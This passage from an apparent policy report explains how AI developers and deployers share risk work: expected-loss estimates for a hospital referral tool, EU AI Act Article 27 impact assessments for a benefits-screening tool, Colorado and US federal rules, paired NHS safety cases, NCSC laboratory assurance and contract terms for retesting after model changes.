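The team can then draw a fault tree, which starts with a harm and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a patient waits dangerously long only if the tool misses the letter, the nurse fails to catch the error and the family doctor does not chase the appointment. If the chances are 2%, 50% and 80%, the combined chance is 0.8%, or eight of the hospital's 1,000 urgent letters. This calculation is correct only if the second and third figures describe cases in which the earlier safeguards have failed. A badly written letter may confuse both the tool and the nurse, so using the nurse's usual success rate could underestimate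 the risk.

Who takes part in the risk analysis matters as much as the method. The UK government recommends including technical, legal and security staff, people who know the work, and users. At the hospital, a booking clerk knows what happens to a letter on a Friday evening, and the complaints manager knows what earlier delays led to. The government's description of users may not cover patients, so the hospital should also invite a patient representative.

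The government also warns that AI projects often lack historical data for estimating how likely a failure is. The hospital has better evidence about the consequences, because letters were misdirected or lost long before it bought the tool. Old incident reports, compensation claims and waiting times can help it estimate how serious a miss would be.

### How deployers get the cost wrong

A deployer may count only the costs it pays. Suppose that only £10,000 of the £50,000 cost of a miss falls on the hospital's budget, and patients and their families bear the rest. If the hospital left out their share, a miss would seem to cost only 250 times as much as a false alarm. The hospital would then choose the original setting, and the tool would miss an extra 15 urgent letters a year.

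People may also judge the harm from errors by what they see. A false alarm annoys a specialist the same morning, while a miss may be discovered months later in another department, or never. Staff who estimate from memory are therefore likely to give false alarms too much weight.

A team that has spent a year choosing a product may prefer a low estimate of the harm from failure because it justifies the purchase. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests giving testing and evaluation to people outside the project, to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon earlier spending. The hospital could do the same with its estimates of harm, and ask doctors, managers and patient representatives for separate figures before they meet.

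Deployers can also overestimate the consequences of failure. If the hospital assumed every miss would cause a death, it might reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its nurses do now. It should compare the tool's expected loss with the loss under the current process, including the letters that nurses already misfile.

An estimate can also become wrong when the use changes. ETSI's implementation guide suggests rating hidden instructions and bias as high risks for a chatbot used in recruitment, but as low risks for one used to summarise internal documents. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, also advises organisations to consider how and where they use a system when assessing its risks. If the personnel department starts pasting CVs into a tool that the hospital bought to summarise minutes, the old rating no longer applies.

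### Does ETSI require deployers to report consequences?

The ETSI standard does not expressly require deployers to tell developers what the consequences of a failure would be. Most of the information it covers goes from developer to deployer, including unresolved threats, security updates and the material for staff guidance. The deployer must choose controls that suit its own tolerance for risk, but does not have to share its reasoning. Several provisions come close to requiring deployers to disclose the consequences of failure.

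- Before an organisation decides to create an AI system, it must document the problem it wants to solve and the security risks. A hospital that commissions a tool could include the cost of failure, but ETSI does not require it to send the document to the developer. A hospital that buys a finished product may not be covered at all.
- Developers should check that they have built in the security controls that the data custodian specified. The hospital's records department could therefore ask for encryption without explaining what a leak would do to patients.
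- Both sides must publish a policy on how people can report security weaknesses. A report under this policy would describe the weakness, and might say nothing about its effects on a particular customer.
- The developer and deployer may discuss consequences while they plan the deployer's security test, but they don't have to.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the requirement out. The standard sets a baseline for security, and a developer with 5,000 customers cannot build a separate version for each. A small clinic might struggle to produce a useful estimate of the harm a failure would cause. Deployers can also act on much of what they know without telling anyone, for instance by restricting the tool's access to records or adding a second check.

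These arguments do not help when only the developer can make the necessary change. If the developer has fixed the threshold at the original setting, the hospital loses £354,000 a year more than it needs to, however well it understands its own costs. The AI Act requires deployers to report risks and serious incidents to the provider, which gives the provider some information, but often only after something has gone wrong. By then the developer has already chosen its training data, tests and default settings.

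The developer and its customers can solve the threshold problem without disclosing what errors would cost. The developer can publish the miss and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, and each customer can calculate which threshold suits it best. But the developer needs to hear about those costs earlier, when it decides on training data and the size of tests. A hospital could attach a short statement to its tender, such as this one with invented figures.

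> We receive about 100,000 referral letters a year, of which about 1,000 are urgent. Six in ten urgent letters arrive as scanned faxes. If your tool puts an urgent letter in the routine queue, the patient could wait four months. We estimate that a miss costs £35,000 to £100,000 on average, including harm to the patient, and that a false alarm costs £30 to £50. We can accept no more than eight uncorrected misses a year. Please give us the miss and false-alarm rates at each setting you offer, with separate figures for typed letters and faxes, and tell us how many urgent letters you tested the tool on.

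The ranges are wide, but even with the lowest cost for a miss and the highest for a false alarm, a miss costs 700 times as much. With the error rates in the earlier example, the cautious setting would therefore be better anywhere in these ranges. The statement contains no patient data and little that the hospital would need to keep secret.

If the tool runs on another company's language model, the model's maker also needs some of this information, but it cannot read a statement from every hospital. The tool's developer could combine its customers' statements into a few requirements, such as a maximum miss rate for faxes and a minimum notice period before the model changes, and negotiate them with the model's maker.

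## Who carries out the impact assessment?

The deployer usually carries out the impact assessment, because it concerns a particular use of a system. The developer assesses risks too, but often before it knows who its customers will be. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require public bodies and some private deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and social assistance. Data protection law already requires a similar assessment of many systems that process personal data.

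An estimate of expected loss is useful in an impact assessment, but it isn't enough. For example, an office that wrongly delays 2,800 benefit payments a year also needs to know whose payments it delays and whether those people can get the decision changed.

### What the developer assesses

A software company might sell city benefits offices a tool that screens claims by giving each one a score. Caseworkers check the high-scoring claims before the office pays them. Annex III of the AI Act covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits, so the tool would normally be high-risk.

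Article 9 requires the company, as the provider, to evaluate the risks of using the tool for its intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The company should plan for the possibility that an overworked office will reject every high-scoring claim without reading it, but it probably does not have to foresee an office selling the scores to landlords.

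Article 9(3), as amended, also limits the provider's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If claimants in one city wait six weeks because the office has only two caseworkers, the provider cannot fix the staff shortage by changing the software.

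Before selling the tool, the company has to test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. It must consider whether the tool is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, and judge the residual risk acceptable. It makes that judgement for its customers in general. After the sale, it also has to evaluate risks that appear in its monitoring data, so offices can influence its assessment by reporting problems.

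European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18228, a standard for this work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes it as covering risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

### Which deployers must assess the impact on rights?

Article 27 of the Act requires two groups of deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The first is public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, which must do one for most Annex III uses. The second is any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

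| Deployer and use | Does Article 27 apply? |
|---|---|
| City office screening benefit claims | Yes |
| Private bank scoring loan applicants | Yes |
| Public hospital sorting job applicants' CVs | Yes |
| Private retailer sorting job applicants' CVs | No |
| Public hospital using a referral tool that is high-risk only as a medical device | No |
| Public water company using AI as a safety component of the water supply | No, because Article 27 excludes critical infrastructure |

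The retailer's software could reject a qualified applicant just as unfairly as the hospital's, but only the hospital has to carry out the assessment. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises Article 27's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

The deployer has to set out:

- (a) the process in which it will use the system
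- (b) how long and how often it will use it
- (c) which people and groups the use is likely to affect
- (d) the specific harms they could suffer, taking account of the provider's instructions
- (e) how people will oversee the system, according to those instructions
- (f) what it will do if the harms occur, including internal governance and complaints.

The deployer must finish the assessment before first using the system and update it if any of the information in it changes. The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results, except in certain urgent cases. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for the authority's approval, and it sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon its plan.

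The European Commission's AI Office has to supply a questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment. It published a draft in November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online form.

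### Reusing other people's work

The Act lets a deployer rely on its own earlier assessments or the provider's existing one in "similar cases", but does not define "similar". If the benefits office extends the tool from one district to another with the same kinds of claimant and the same caseworkers, its first assessment should need few changes. The provider's assessment could supply the error rates and a list of likely harms, but it can't describe the office's staffing, letters or complaints desk. The provider also has an interest in making the sale, so the office should check any statement that a harm is unlikely.

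The office may already have written part of the assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. One of its examples is automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, here the benefits office, must carry out the assessment.

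A data protection assessment describes how the data will be used, explains why that use is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and sets out safeguards. Assessing necessity is valuable because Article 27 does not directly require it. For example, the office might find that a simple check for missing documents would catch most faulty claims without scoring anyone. The GDPR also requires an organisation to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", and to consult the data protection authority before starting if it cannot reduce a high risk.

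Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the deployer to use the provider's instructions in its data protection assessment. The office needs to know, for example, which personal data affect the score and how accurate the tool is for different groups. But the data protection duty already applies, so an office that buys the tool before the rules on instructions take effect has to rely on its contract for these facts.

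In 2026, the European Parliament and Council made it easier to combine the two assessments. The original Article 27 required the fundamental rights assessment to "complement" the data protection one. The amended version lets deployers refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them across. A combined assessment can still be long; DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is 64 pages when blank.

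### A benefits office fills in the form

The office in this example receives 40,000 claims a year. The table lists the six items in Article 27 and who can supply the information for each.

| Line | Developer | Benefits office | Staff users | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | Where the tool is meant to fit | Steps from claim to payment | Shortcuts they take when busy | Which letters they find confusing |
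| (b) Time and frequency | Date of the next version | 40,000 claims a year, three-year contract | Months when claims pile up | Whether they must claim repeatedly |
| (c) People | Groups in the test data | Who claims in this city | Who needs help with the form | People the office forgot, such as claimants' children |
| (d) Harms | Error rates for each group | Length of delays | Errors they see again and again | What a delay costs them |
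| (e) Oversight | How to read and overrule a score | Who checks claims, with what authority | How long a check really takes | Whether they can reach a person |
| (f) Response | How to switch the tool off | Back payments, complaints, rules for suspending use | How to report a pattern | Whether they could use the complaints process |

Line (d) needs information from all four. Suppose the company reports that the tool flags 7.4% of correct claims. The office runs the tool on last year's 40,000 claims, without affecting any payments, and separates the results by the claimant's type of earnings.

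| Claimants | Correct claims | Correct claims flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 8,000 | 1,600 | 20% |
| Regular or no earnings | 30,000 | 1,200 | 4% |
| All | 38,000 | 2,800 | 7.4% |

The company's figure is right, but people with irregular earnings are five times as likely as other claimants to have a correct claim held back. The office could not have calculated this from the overall rate, and the company might not have known that a fifth of the city's claimants are paid by the shift. The trial also has a weakness, because some of last year's "correct" claims may contain errors that nobody looked for.

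The office's entry might then read as follows, with invented figures and the source of each fact in brackets.

> In an office trial using the developer's test instructions, the tool was five times as likely to flag a correct claim if the claimant had irregular earnings. According to office records, a flagged claim takes six weeks longer. Caseworkers say this is mainly because payslips arrive one at a time. In a meeting with 12 claimants, two said they had received an eviction notice during such a delay.

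Twelve people can tell the office about a harm that its own records would miss, such as eviction, but they are too few to show how common it is. The office could then ask landlords or an advice charity about that.

Comparing ethnic groups or disabled claimants would be harder, because the law strictly limits the use of such sensitive data. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed deployers to use the data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases, if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The deployer must not let other parties access the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The office would therefore have to run the test itself rather than send its disability records to the company, though it might need the company's help to design the test.

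The office could copy the company's instruction that "a trained caseworker must check every flagged claim" into line (e), but it might not have enough caseworkers to follow it. The tool flags 4,000 claims a year, of which 1,200 have real errors. If each check takes 90 minutes, the office needs 6,000 hours a year, or almost four full-time caseworkers at 1,600 hours each. With only two, it would finish just over half the checks, and the six-week delay would grow. Only the caseworkers can say whether 90 minutes is realistic.

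For line (f), the office could pay any flagged claim provisionally after 14 days and recover the money if the claim proves wrong. It could also promise to suspend the tool if the gap between groups does not narrow within three months. These measures would protect claimants more than a general promise to "monitor for bias", because a caseworker or an advice charity could tell whether the office had carried them out.

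### How other schemes divide the work

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to carry out impact assessments of high-risk systems, and developers to give them the information they needed to do so. The Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

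The new law drops the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Duball reports in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that the law still provides for disclosures about intended and harmful uses, categories of training data and instructions for human oversight. A Colorado benefits office could use all of these if it chose to write an assessment, but the law no longer requires the office to write one or the developer to support that task.

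Developers have a further reason to describe intended uses carefully. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the new law makes them liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. A developer that described those uses narrowly would therefore warn the customer and limit its own liability.

Colorado has moved some of the deployer's work from before a decision to after it. If a system contributes to an adverse decision, the deployer must explain the system's role to the person within 30 days. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the deployer must also give the person a simple way to find out more, including the system's version number, its developer and the sources of the personal data it used. This could help a claimant who has already lost a payment to challenge the decision.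 An impact assessment beforehand might have prevented the loss, or revealed a pattern that no single claimant could see.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the replacement of Colorado's 2024 AI law to growing concerns about overregulation. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the change removes many important safety and testing requirements. Nobody ever had to comply with the 2024 law, so neither supporters nor critics of the change can point to what its assessments achieved.

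Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, makes US federal agencies responsible for the impact assessment of high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment must cover the system's purpose, its expected benefits, the quality of the data and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work directly on the system must also review the assessment. Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require such an independent review.

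If a vendor won't let an agency see the code, model or data, the memorandum says the agency has to test the system in another way, such as by sending it trial cases and studying the outputs. For the benefits tool, that would resemble the trial on last year's claims. Such a test could reveal the gap between groups but might not explain it.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI recommendations on impact assessments, but sets no requirements. It covers when to carry out an assessment, when to repeat it, and how to document the benefits and harms for individuals, groups and society. The developer and deployer could each write an assessment and exchange them, which would be easier if both used the same headings.

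### How good are completed assessments?

No deployer has to comply with Article 27 yet, so nobody can judge how well it works. The first organised evidence may come from the Commission's trial, in which deployers will apply the draft template to one of their own systems. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. The trial would be most useful if it recorded how many hours each deployer spent and which questions they could not answer without the developer.

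Experience with similar duties is not encouraging. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly independent bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, or fewer than 5%. The true compliance rate is unknown. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is not covered.

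Auditors in New York also struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that built the tools, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 16 people working with the audit system there. A bias audit is narrower than an impact assessment but needs some of the same figures. If paid specialists struggle to get them, a benefits office without a strong contract may do no better.

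An assessment can find a serious problem but leave much unexamined. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported on an internal analysis by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions of a system that screens requests for advance benefit payments. The analysis found that the system wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others, depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet analysed differences by race, sex or religion. The results became public only because campaigners obtained them under freedom of information law.

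These cases arose under different rules in New York and Britain, and they are weak evidence of the average quality of assessments. But they suggest checks an authority could make when it receives an assessment. It could look at which groups the deployer left out and which of the developer's figures the deployer used without testing them locally. It could also ask what the deployer changed as a result of the assessment. If the benefits office wrote 64 pages and changed neither its staffing nor its letters, it may have started the assessment after making its decision.

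### Can small deployers do this work?

A small office may not have the staff to carry out an impact assessment. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lists eight roles for a public body's risk team, though one person may hold several. In a town with 12 administrative staff, the same person might have to act as the lawyer, the data specialist and the manager who wants the AI system.

Asking every deployer for a full assessment can also be wasteful. If 300 offices buy the same tool and each spends 120 hours assessing it, they spend 36,000 hours in total. Much of that time would go on describing the same software and listing the same possible harms, and on this view the assessments would mostly be copied text. Developers could write the shared part once, with better access to the facts.

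The argument for leaving the duty with deployers is that the developer cannot know some of the relevant facts. In the example, the developer could not have reported the shortage of caseworkers, the slow arrival of payslips or the evictions. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) argues in *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) that rights assessments also lead to better-performing technology. That may be true when an assessment uncovers a fault like the one with irregular earnings, but FRA's task is to protect rights, so it would be expected to favour such assessments.

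Article 27 also does not apply to many small businesses. A shop that buys CV-sorting software, for example, does not have to carry out this assessment. The difficult cases are small towns and small organisations that provide public services, such as a charity that runs a job centre, because the demands on them could grow. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum, so national governments may ask more of public deployers, while the duties of providers are the same across the EU. If that is right, a government could require its benefits offices to investigate more harms but could not make the developer supply more information.

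ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through the assessment in five phases. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Such tools can help an office notice a right it had overlooked, but they don't show how long a check takes or what happens to a tenant whose payment is late.

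A fixed list of rights can also lead assessors to miss harms. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that the dangers of AI go beyond the 23 rights that the Act identifies. Talking to affected people is one way to find harms that the form leaves out. Article 27 does not require this, but *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory method, notes that recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders. Even a small office could invite a dozen claimants to a meeting, which would probably cost less than a statistical trial.

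The strongest objection to small deployers doing the work therefore applies mainly to the technical part of line (d), which offices could share. The developer could publish error rates by group and a ready-made trial that runs on an office's past claims. A regional association could employ one analyst to help all 300 offices. If the association did 80 of the 120 hours once for everyone, the total would fall from 36,000 hours to 12,080. Each office would still spend 40 hours assessing the effects on its own claimants, staff and complaints process. If an office with two caseworkers copied this local assessment from a neighbour with four, it would miss the delay that causes most of the harm.

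## How do two organisations combine their evidence into one assurance case?

The developer states what its system can do and lists the assumptions behind that claim. The deployer then checks each assumption in its own workplace. If they all hold, the deployer can include the developer's evidence in its own assurance case. If one fails, the deployer has to fix the problem, find other evidence or reopen the claim with the developer.

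### A claim and its assumptions

Suppose the developer of the referral tool claims that version 4, on the cautious setting, misses no more than 0.5% of urgent letters. The hospital receives 1,000 urgent letters a year, so it would expect at most five misses, which is within its limit of eight. The developer lists four assumptions, and the hospital checks them.

| Assumption | How the hospital checks it | Result |
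|---|---|---|
| The tool runs on the cautious setting | Reads the settings on the live system | Holds |
| The letters are in English | Reads a sample of 500 | Holds |
| Each computer file contains one letter | Watches the post room for a week | Fails |
| Nurses can move a letter to the other queue | Asks a nurse on each shift to do it | Holds |

The post room scans letters in batches, and 3% of letters end up in a file behind another letter. The tool reads only the first letter in each file, so as many as 30 urgent letters a year could reach the routine queue unread. Adding the ordinary misses brings the total to about 35. The developer's test results are still correct, but they came from a test in which the tool read every letter.

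A failed assumption doesn't prove that the claim is false. The clerks might already be taking out urgent-looking letters before they scan the rest. But until the hospital has checked, it has no good evidence for the claim. It could repair the case in several ways:

- buy a scanner that starts a new file for each letter, and test that it does
- ask the developer to make the tool detect files with several letters and pass them to a person, which would mean a new version and new tests
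- use the tool only for letters that arrive electronically, and sort the post by hand.

Ordering the clerks to scan every letter separately would be cheaper, but Spencer (2023) warns against this kind of solution in *Assurance by Principle*, a study of a British scheme for testing product security. He advises customers to adapt the argument to how their staff actually work, rather than impose its assumptions as rules. Staff who fear blame may not report breaking a rule, and the assurance case would then record the assumption as true when it was false. The hospital can still issue the instruction, but it needs to count the letters in each file before it treats the assumption as met.

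Even assumptions that seem safe add some doubt. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the four assumptions, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%, because the 5% doubts can add up to 20%. A developer can strengthen the case by removing an assumption, for example by making the tool able to handle batches.

Both organisations may also overlook an assumption. Spencer describes a recent version of the assurance case method in which assessors record "defeaters", conditions that would undermine the argument. If asked, a post room clerk could probably have named the batches immediately.

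Evidence about separate components can also fail to support a claim about the whole system. Powell and Oswald cite Cobbe and colleagues' warning that statistical guarantees may not hold once systems are combined, and that testers may have assumed different attackers for each component. For example, the language model's developer might have tested it against people typing into a chat window, while the referral tool takes scanned letters from strangers.

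### A system card that both sides fill in

Powell and Oswald's 2024 report for the Alan Turing Institute proposes that supplier and customer write a single document together, called a "system card". It is a form with a space for evidence beside each instruction, unlike the free-form system cards that AI companies publish. Powell and Oswald conducted 28 interviews and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

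| Part of the card | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Summary | The system, its use, the people responsible and the main concerns |
| 2. Mission and legal basis | Why the customer wants the system, how it fits existing work, and which options without AI the customer considered |
| 3. Supply chain | Who built each part, and where the data, models, hardware and computing power came from |
| 4. Performance and security | Test results, the reasons for choosing those tests, and the remaining security risks |
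| 5. Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy |
| 6. Continuing requirements | Staff skills, monitoring, and dates for updates and reviews |

The customer completes the second part alone, while the supplier's help is useful for three of the others. If the supplier will not provide something, the customer fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The people who fill in the card should not also judge it.

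The card comes with rules on evidence because one government interviewee complained that people could just write an opinion in existing model documentation. Powell and Oswald considered a fixed list of tests, which makes products easy to compare but encourages box-ticking and works poorly for qualities such as fairness. They also considered an open menu of methods, which is flexible but leaves suppliers unsure what to choose. Their compromise is a short list of approved methods, with advice on choosing between them and completed cards as examples. They left writing this guidance to later work.

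They rejected a full structured argument as the standard format because it is laborious to write, hard for reviewers to follow and difficult to compare between products. The card is more practical, but it makes conflicts easier to miss. The hospital might mention its batch scanning in the second part, where it describes existing work. The developer doesn't contribute to that part, so the conflict may go unnoticed unless somebody compares the card with the developer's assumptions.

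The 2024 report applies the card only to three hypothetical cases, so it has no results on whether the card leads to better decisions. It recommends trials on real cases.

### Paired safety cases in England's health service

England's health service has two linked standards, so that each organisation writes its own safety case. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the first versions to 2009 and the current ones to 2018.

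Under DCB0129, the manufacturer manages clinical risks, keeps safety documents and appoints a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks suppliers to submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, which lists what could harm patients and what the manufacturer has done about it. The hospital uses these documents to write its own safety case under DCB0160. For the referral tool, the manufacturer's and hospital's hazard logs might contain these entries.

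| | Developer's log | Hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An urgent letter goes to the routine queue | An urgent letter goes to the routine queue |
| Cause | The worrying symptom comes late in a long letter | The letter is behind another one in the same file |
| Control | Cautious setting, tested on 600 urgent letters | New scanner that separates letters, with a daily count |
| Remaining risk | Up to 0.5% of urgent letters | Letters that the scanner fails to separate |
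| Who accepts it | Developer's clinical safety officer | Hospital's clinical safety officer |

Both logs list the same hazard, but only the hospital could have found the second cause. If a hospital copied the developer's log to save time, its paperwork would look complete, but it would still lose letters.

Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the 2018 versions of the two NHS clinical risk management standards, which means they have to take them into account, according to NHS England's review. NHS England's guidance, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, describes compliance as legally required, which is somewhat stronger than the actual duty. Parliament has since created stronger powers. In July 2025 the duty for this type of standard became "must comply", and in February 2026 the law extended it to IT suppliers. The current versions of the two standards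 do not use these powers, but NHS England expects future versions to do so.

The standards already apply to AI used as health IT, although they weren't designed for it. The campaign group Patient Safety Learning objects in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) that they suit predictable software with fixed logic. NHS England accepts that they do not adequately address the new risks of AI. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a manufacturer must meet both DCB0129 and ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, where both apply.

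NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025. All of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and none found another standard that could replace them. This support is not surprising, because many of the participants, who included manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, had probably invested years in the current system. Their criticisms are more informative. They found gaps in AI governance, in how organisations work together and in monitoring after installation, and considered the present compliance checks insufficient. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

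### One laboratory report for many customers

Principles-based assurance, a method from Britain's NCSC, adds a third organisation, an independent laboratory that examines a product and writes a report the developer can show to any number of customers. Spencer, who drew on more than 30 interviews, places the method between a pass-or-fail certificate, which gives little information, and an expensive investigation for a single buyer.

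The NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) contains 18 principles, which set out the security outcomes a connected product should achieve. The NCSC breaks each principle down into claims that a laboratory can check. One principle is that the product should be usable, and its claims include that the product gives a warning when someone has configured it insecurely and makes it easy to recover from errors. Laboratories gather evidence by reading documents, interviewing developers and examining tests. If the evidence for a claim falls short, the laboratory describes the resulting risk, and the customer decides whether that risk matters.

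Spencer's report includes a fictionalised summary that combines observations from real reports in an early trial of the method. The product it describes transfers files between secure networks. It worked as expected, but the laboratory could make it unavailable by flooding it with messages, so the customer had to limit the rate of messages elsewhere in its system. The product also did not check incoming files for malware, so the customer had to do that too.

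A laboratory can't visit every customer, so its report has to leave some questions open. Spencer recommends that each report list the further tests that would add most confidence if done during installation. For the referral tool, the first item might be: "We did not test files that contain more than one letter. If you scan post in batches, test this before use."

The hospital would still need other evidence on sorting, because the NCSC's tests do not assess how well a product does its intended job. The 18 principles concern ordinary software security, such as passwords, updates and logs, and none of their claims mentions AI. NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* says that the tests assume a "commodity threat", meaning attackers with widely available tools rather than a determined specialist.

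The early trial went reasonably well, but with a lot of help from NCSC staff, who reviewed and amended the plans and reports. Laboratories now have to do this themselves. One developer did not know whether the operating system under its product was part of the test. Laboratories issued the first reports under the full scheme by early 2026. In NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT's entry into international markets* (2026), the head of a company that went through the process says it made the product stronger. This is weak evidence because NCC Group sells such assessments. It also comes from a developer rather than a customer who had to use the report.

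### Contract terms that keep the case up to date

An assurance case describes particular versions of a system in a particular setting, so it can go out of date within weeks. The deployer therefore needs the developer's continuing help, and the contract is usually the only way to secure it. An interviewee told Powell and Oswald that "contract is king." Spencer points out that in English law a seller generally has no duty to reveal a product's faults unless the contract requires it.

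They suggest clauses on audits and spot checks, the origin of data, and the reporting and repair of faults. Buyers can start from the model clauses that the City of Amsterdam and the EU have published. The hospital's version might read as follows, with invented time limits.

> With each new version, you will send us its miss and false-alarm rates and an updated list of assumptions. You will give us 30 days' notice before you change the model, its instructions or its default settings, and let us keep the old version for a further 60 days. For two years, you will keep a working copy of every version we have used. We, or a tester we both accept, may inspect your test records once a year and after any serious incident. Each of us will report a suspected fault to the other within one working day. You will not train the tool on our letters without our written consent.

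If a patient comes to harm in March and the developer updates the tool in April, investigators can still use the working copy to run the patient's letter through the March version.

The developer may not be able to promise 30 days' notice if the language model's maker gives it only 14. In that case, the developer should tell the hospital before they sign. The hospital could then prepare a faster test, or plan to sort letters by hand until it has finished testing.

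### Retesting after a change

If the hospital has recorded which evidence depends on which assumption, it can work out which tests to repeat after a change, rather than repeating them all.

| Change | Evidence it could undermine | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Miss and false-alarm rates | Developer's tests and the hospital's trial |
| New screen layout | Nurses' ability to catch errors | Test with planted errors |
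| New scanner | One letter in each file | Count of letters and files |
| New children's clinic | Match between test letters and real ones | Trial on children's letters |
| Small security patch | Probably very little | Quick check that known letters get the same answers |

For a new model, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same 600 past urgent letters. Suppose version 4 misses two of them and version 5 misses eight, with one letter missed by both. The versions disagree on eight letters, and version 5 is wrong on seven of those. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be wrong when they disagreed, and the chance of version 5 being wrong on at least seven of the eight would be 9 in 256, or about 3.5%. The hospital has good reason to keep version 4 and ask the developer what changed.

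This test set becomes less useful if the developer obtains it, because training the next version on the missed letters may fix the errors in those letters and little else. The hospital should therefore keep most of the set to itself and add recent letters each year.

Incident reports can improve the developer's case as well as the hospital's. A useful report gives the version, the setting, the type of letter and the assumption that failed. If the hospital reports its batch files, the developer can ask its other 40 customers how they scan their post. It might learn that nine of them also produce batch files, warn them that week and make the next version detect such files. The NCSC's principles include a claim that developers tell affected customers about vulnerabilities and relevant incidents, but the principles concern security, so a hospital should make sure its contract also covers ordinary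 errors.

### ETSI's specifications for checking conformity

TS 104 216 is one of two ETSI specifications that could support a combined assurance case. It covers conformity with ETSI's AI security standard and was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov.

ETSI's TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), covers security and other requirements that a system has to meet, which can come from laws, standards, company policies or customers. The organisation first turns each requirement into something software can measure and sets a threshold. The software then collects measurements, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. If a result crosses a threshold, somebody corrects the fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked. The EU AI Act does not require this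 method, though ETSI expects future standards to call for something like it.

The hospital's main difficulty would be choosing what to measure. Software can't count missed urgent letters, because nobody knows that a letter was urgent until a person reads it. On the cautious setting, the routine queue receives about 84,000 letters a year. A doctor who reads 50 of them at random each week would read 2,600 a year, or about 3%. With five missed letters a year, the doctor would find one roughly every six or seven years. Even with 35, the doctor would find only about one a year.

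Monitoring the assumption is much easier. Each day, the hospital could compare the number of letters the post room opens with the number of files it creates. On a day with 400 letters, batch scanning would produce only 388 files, a gap of 3%. With an alarm set at 1%, the hospital would discover the problem on the first day. It would still need the doctor's sample, which could reveal a cause of misses that nobody had thought to monitor.

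### Cost and secrecy

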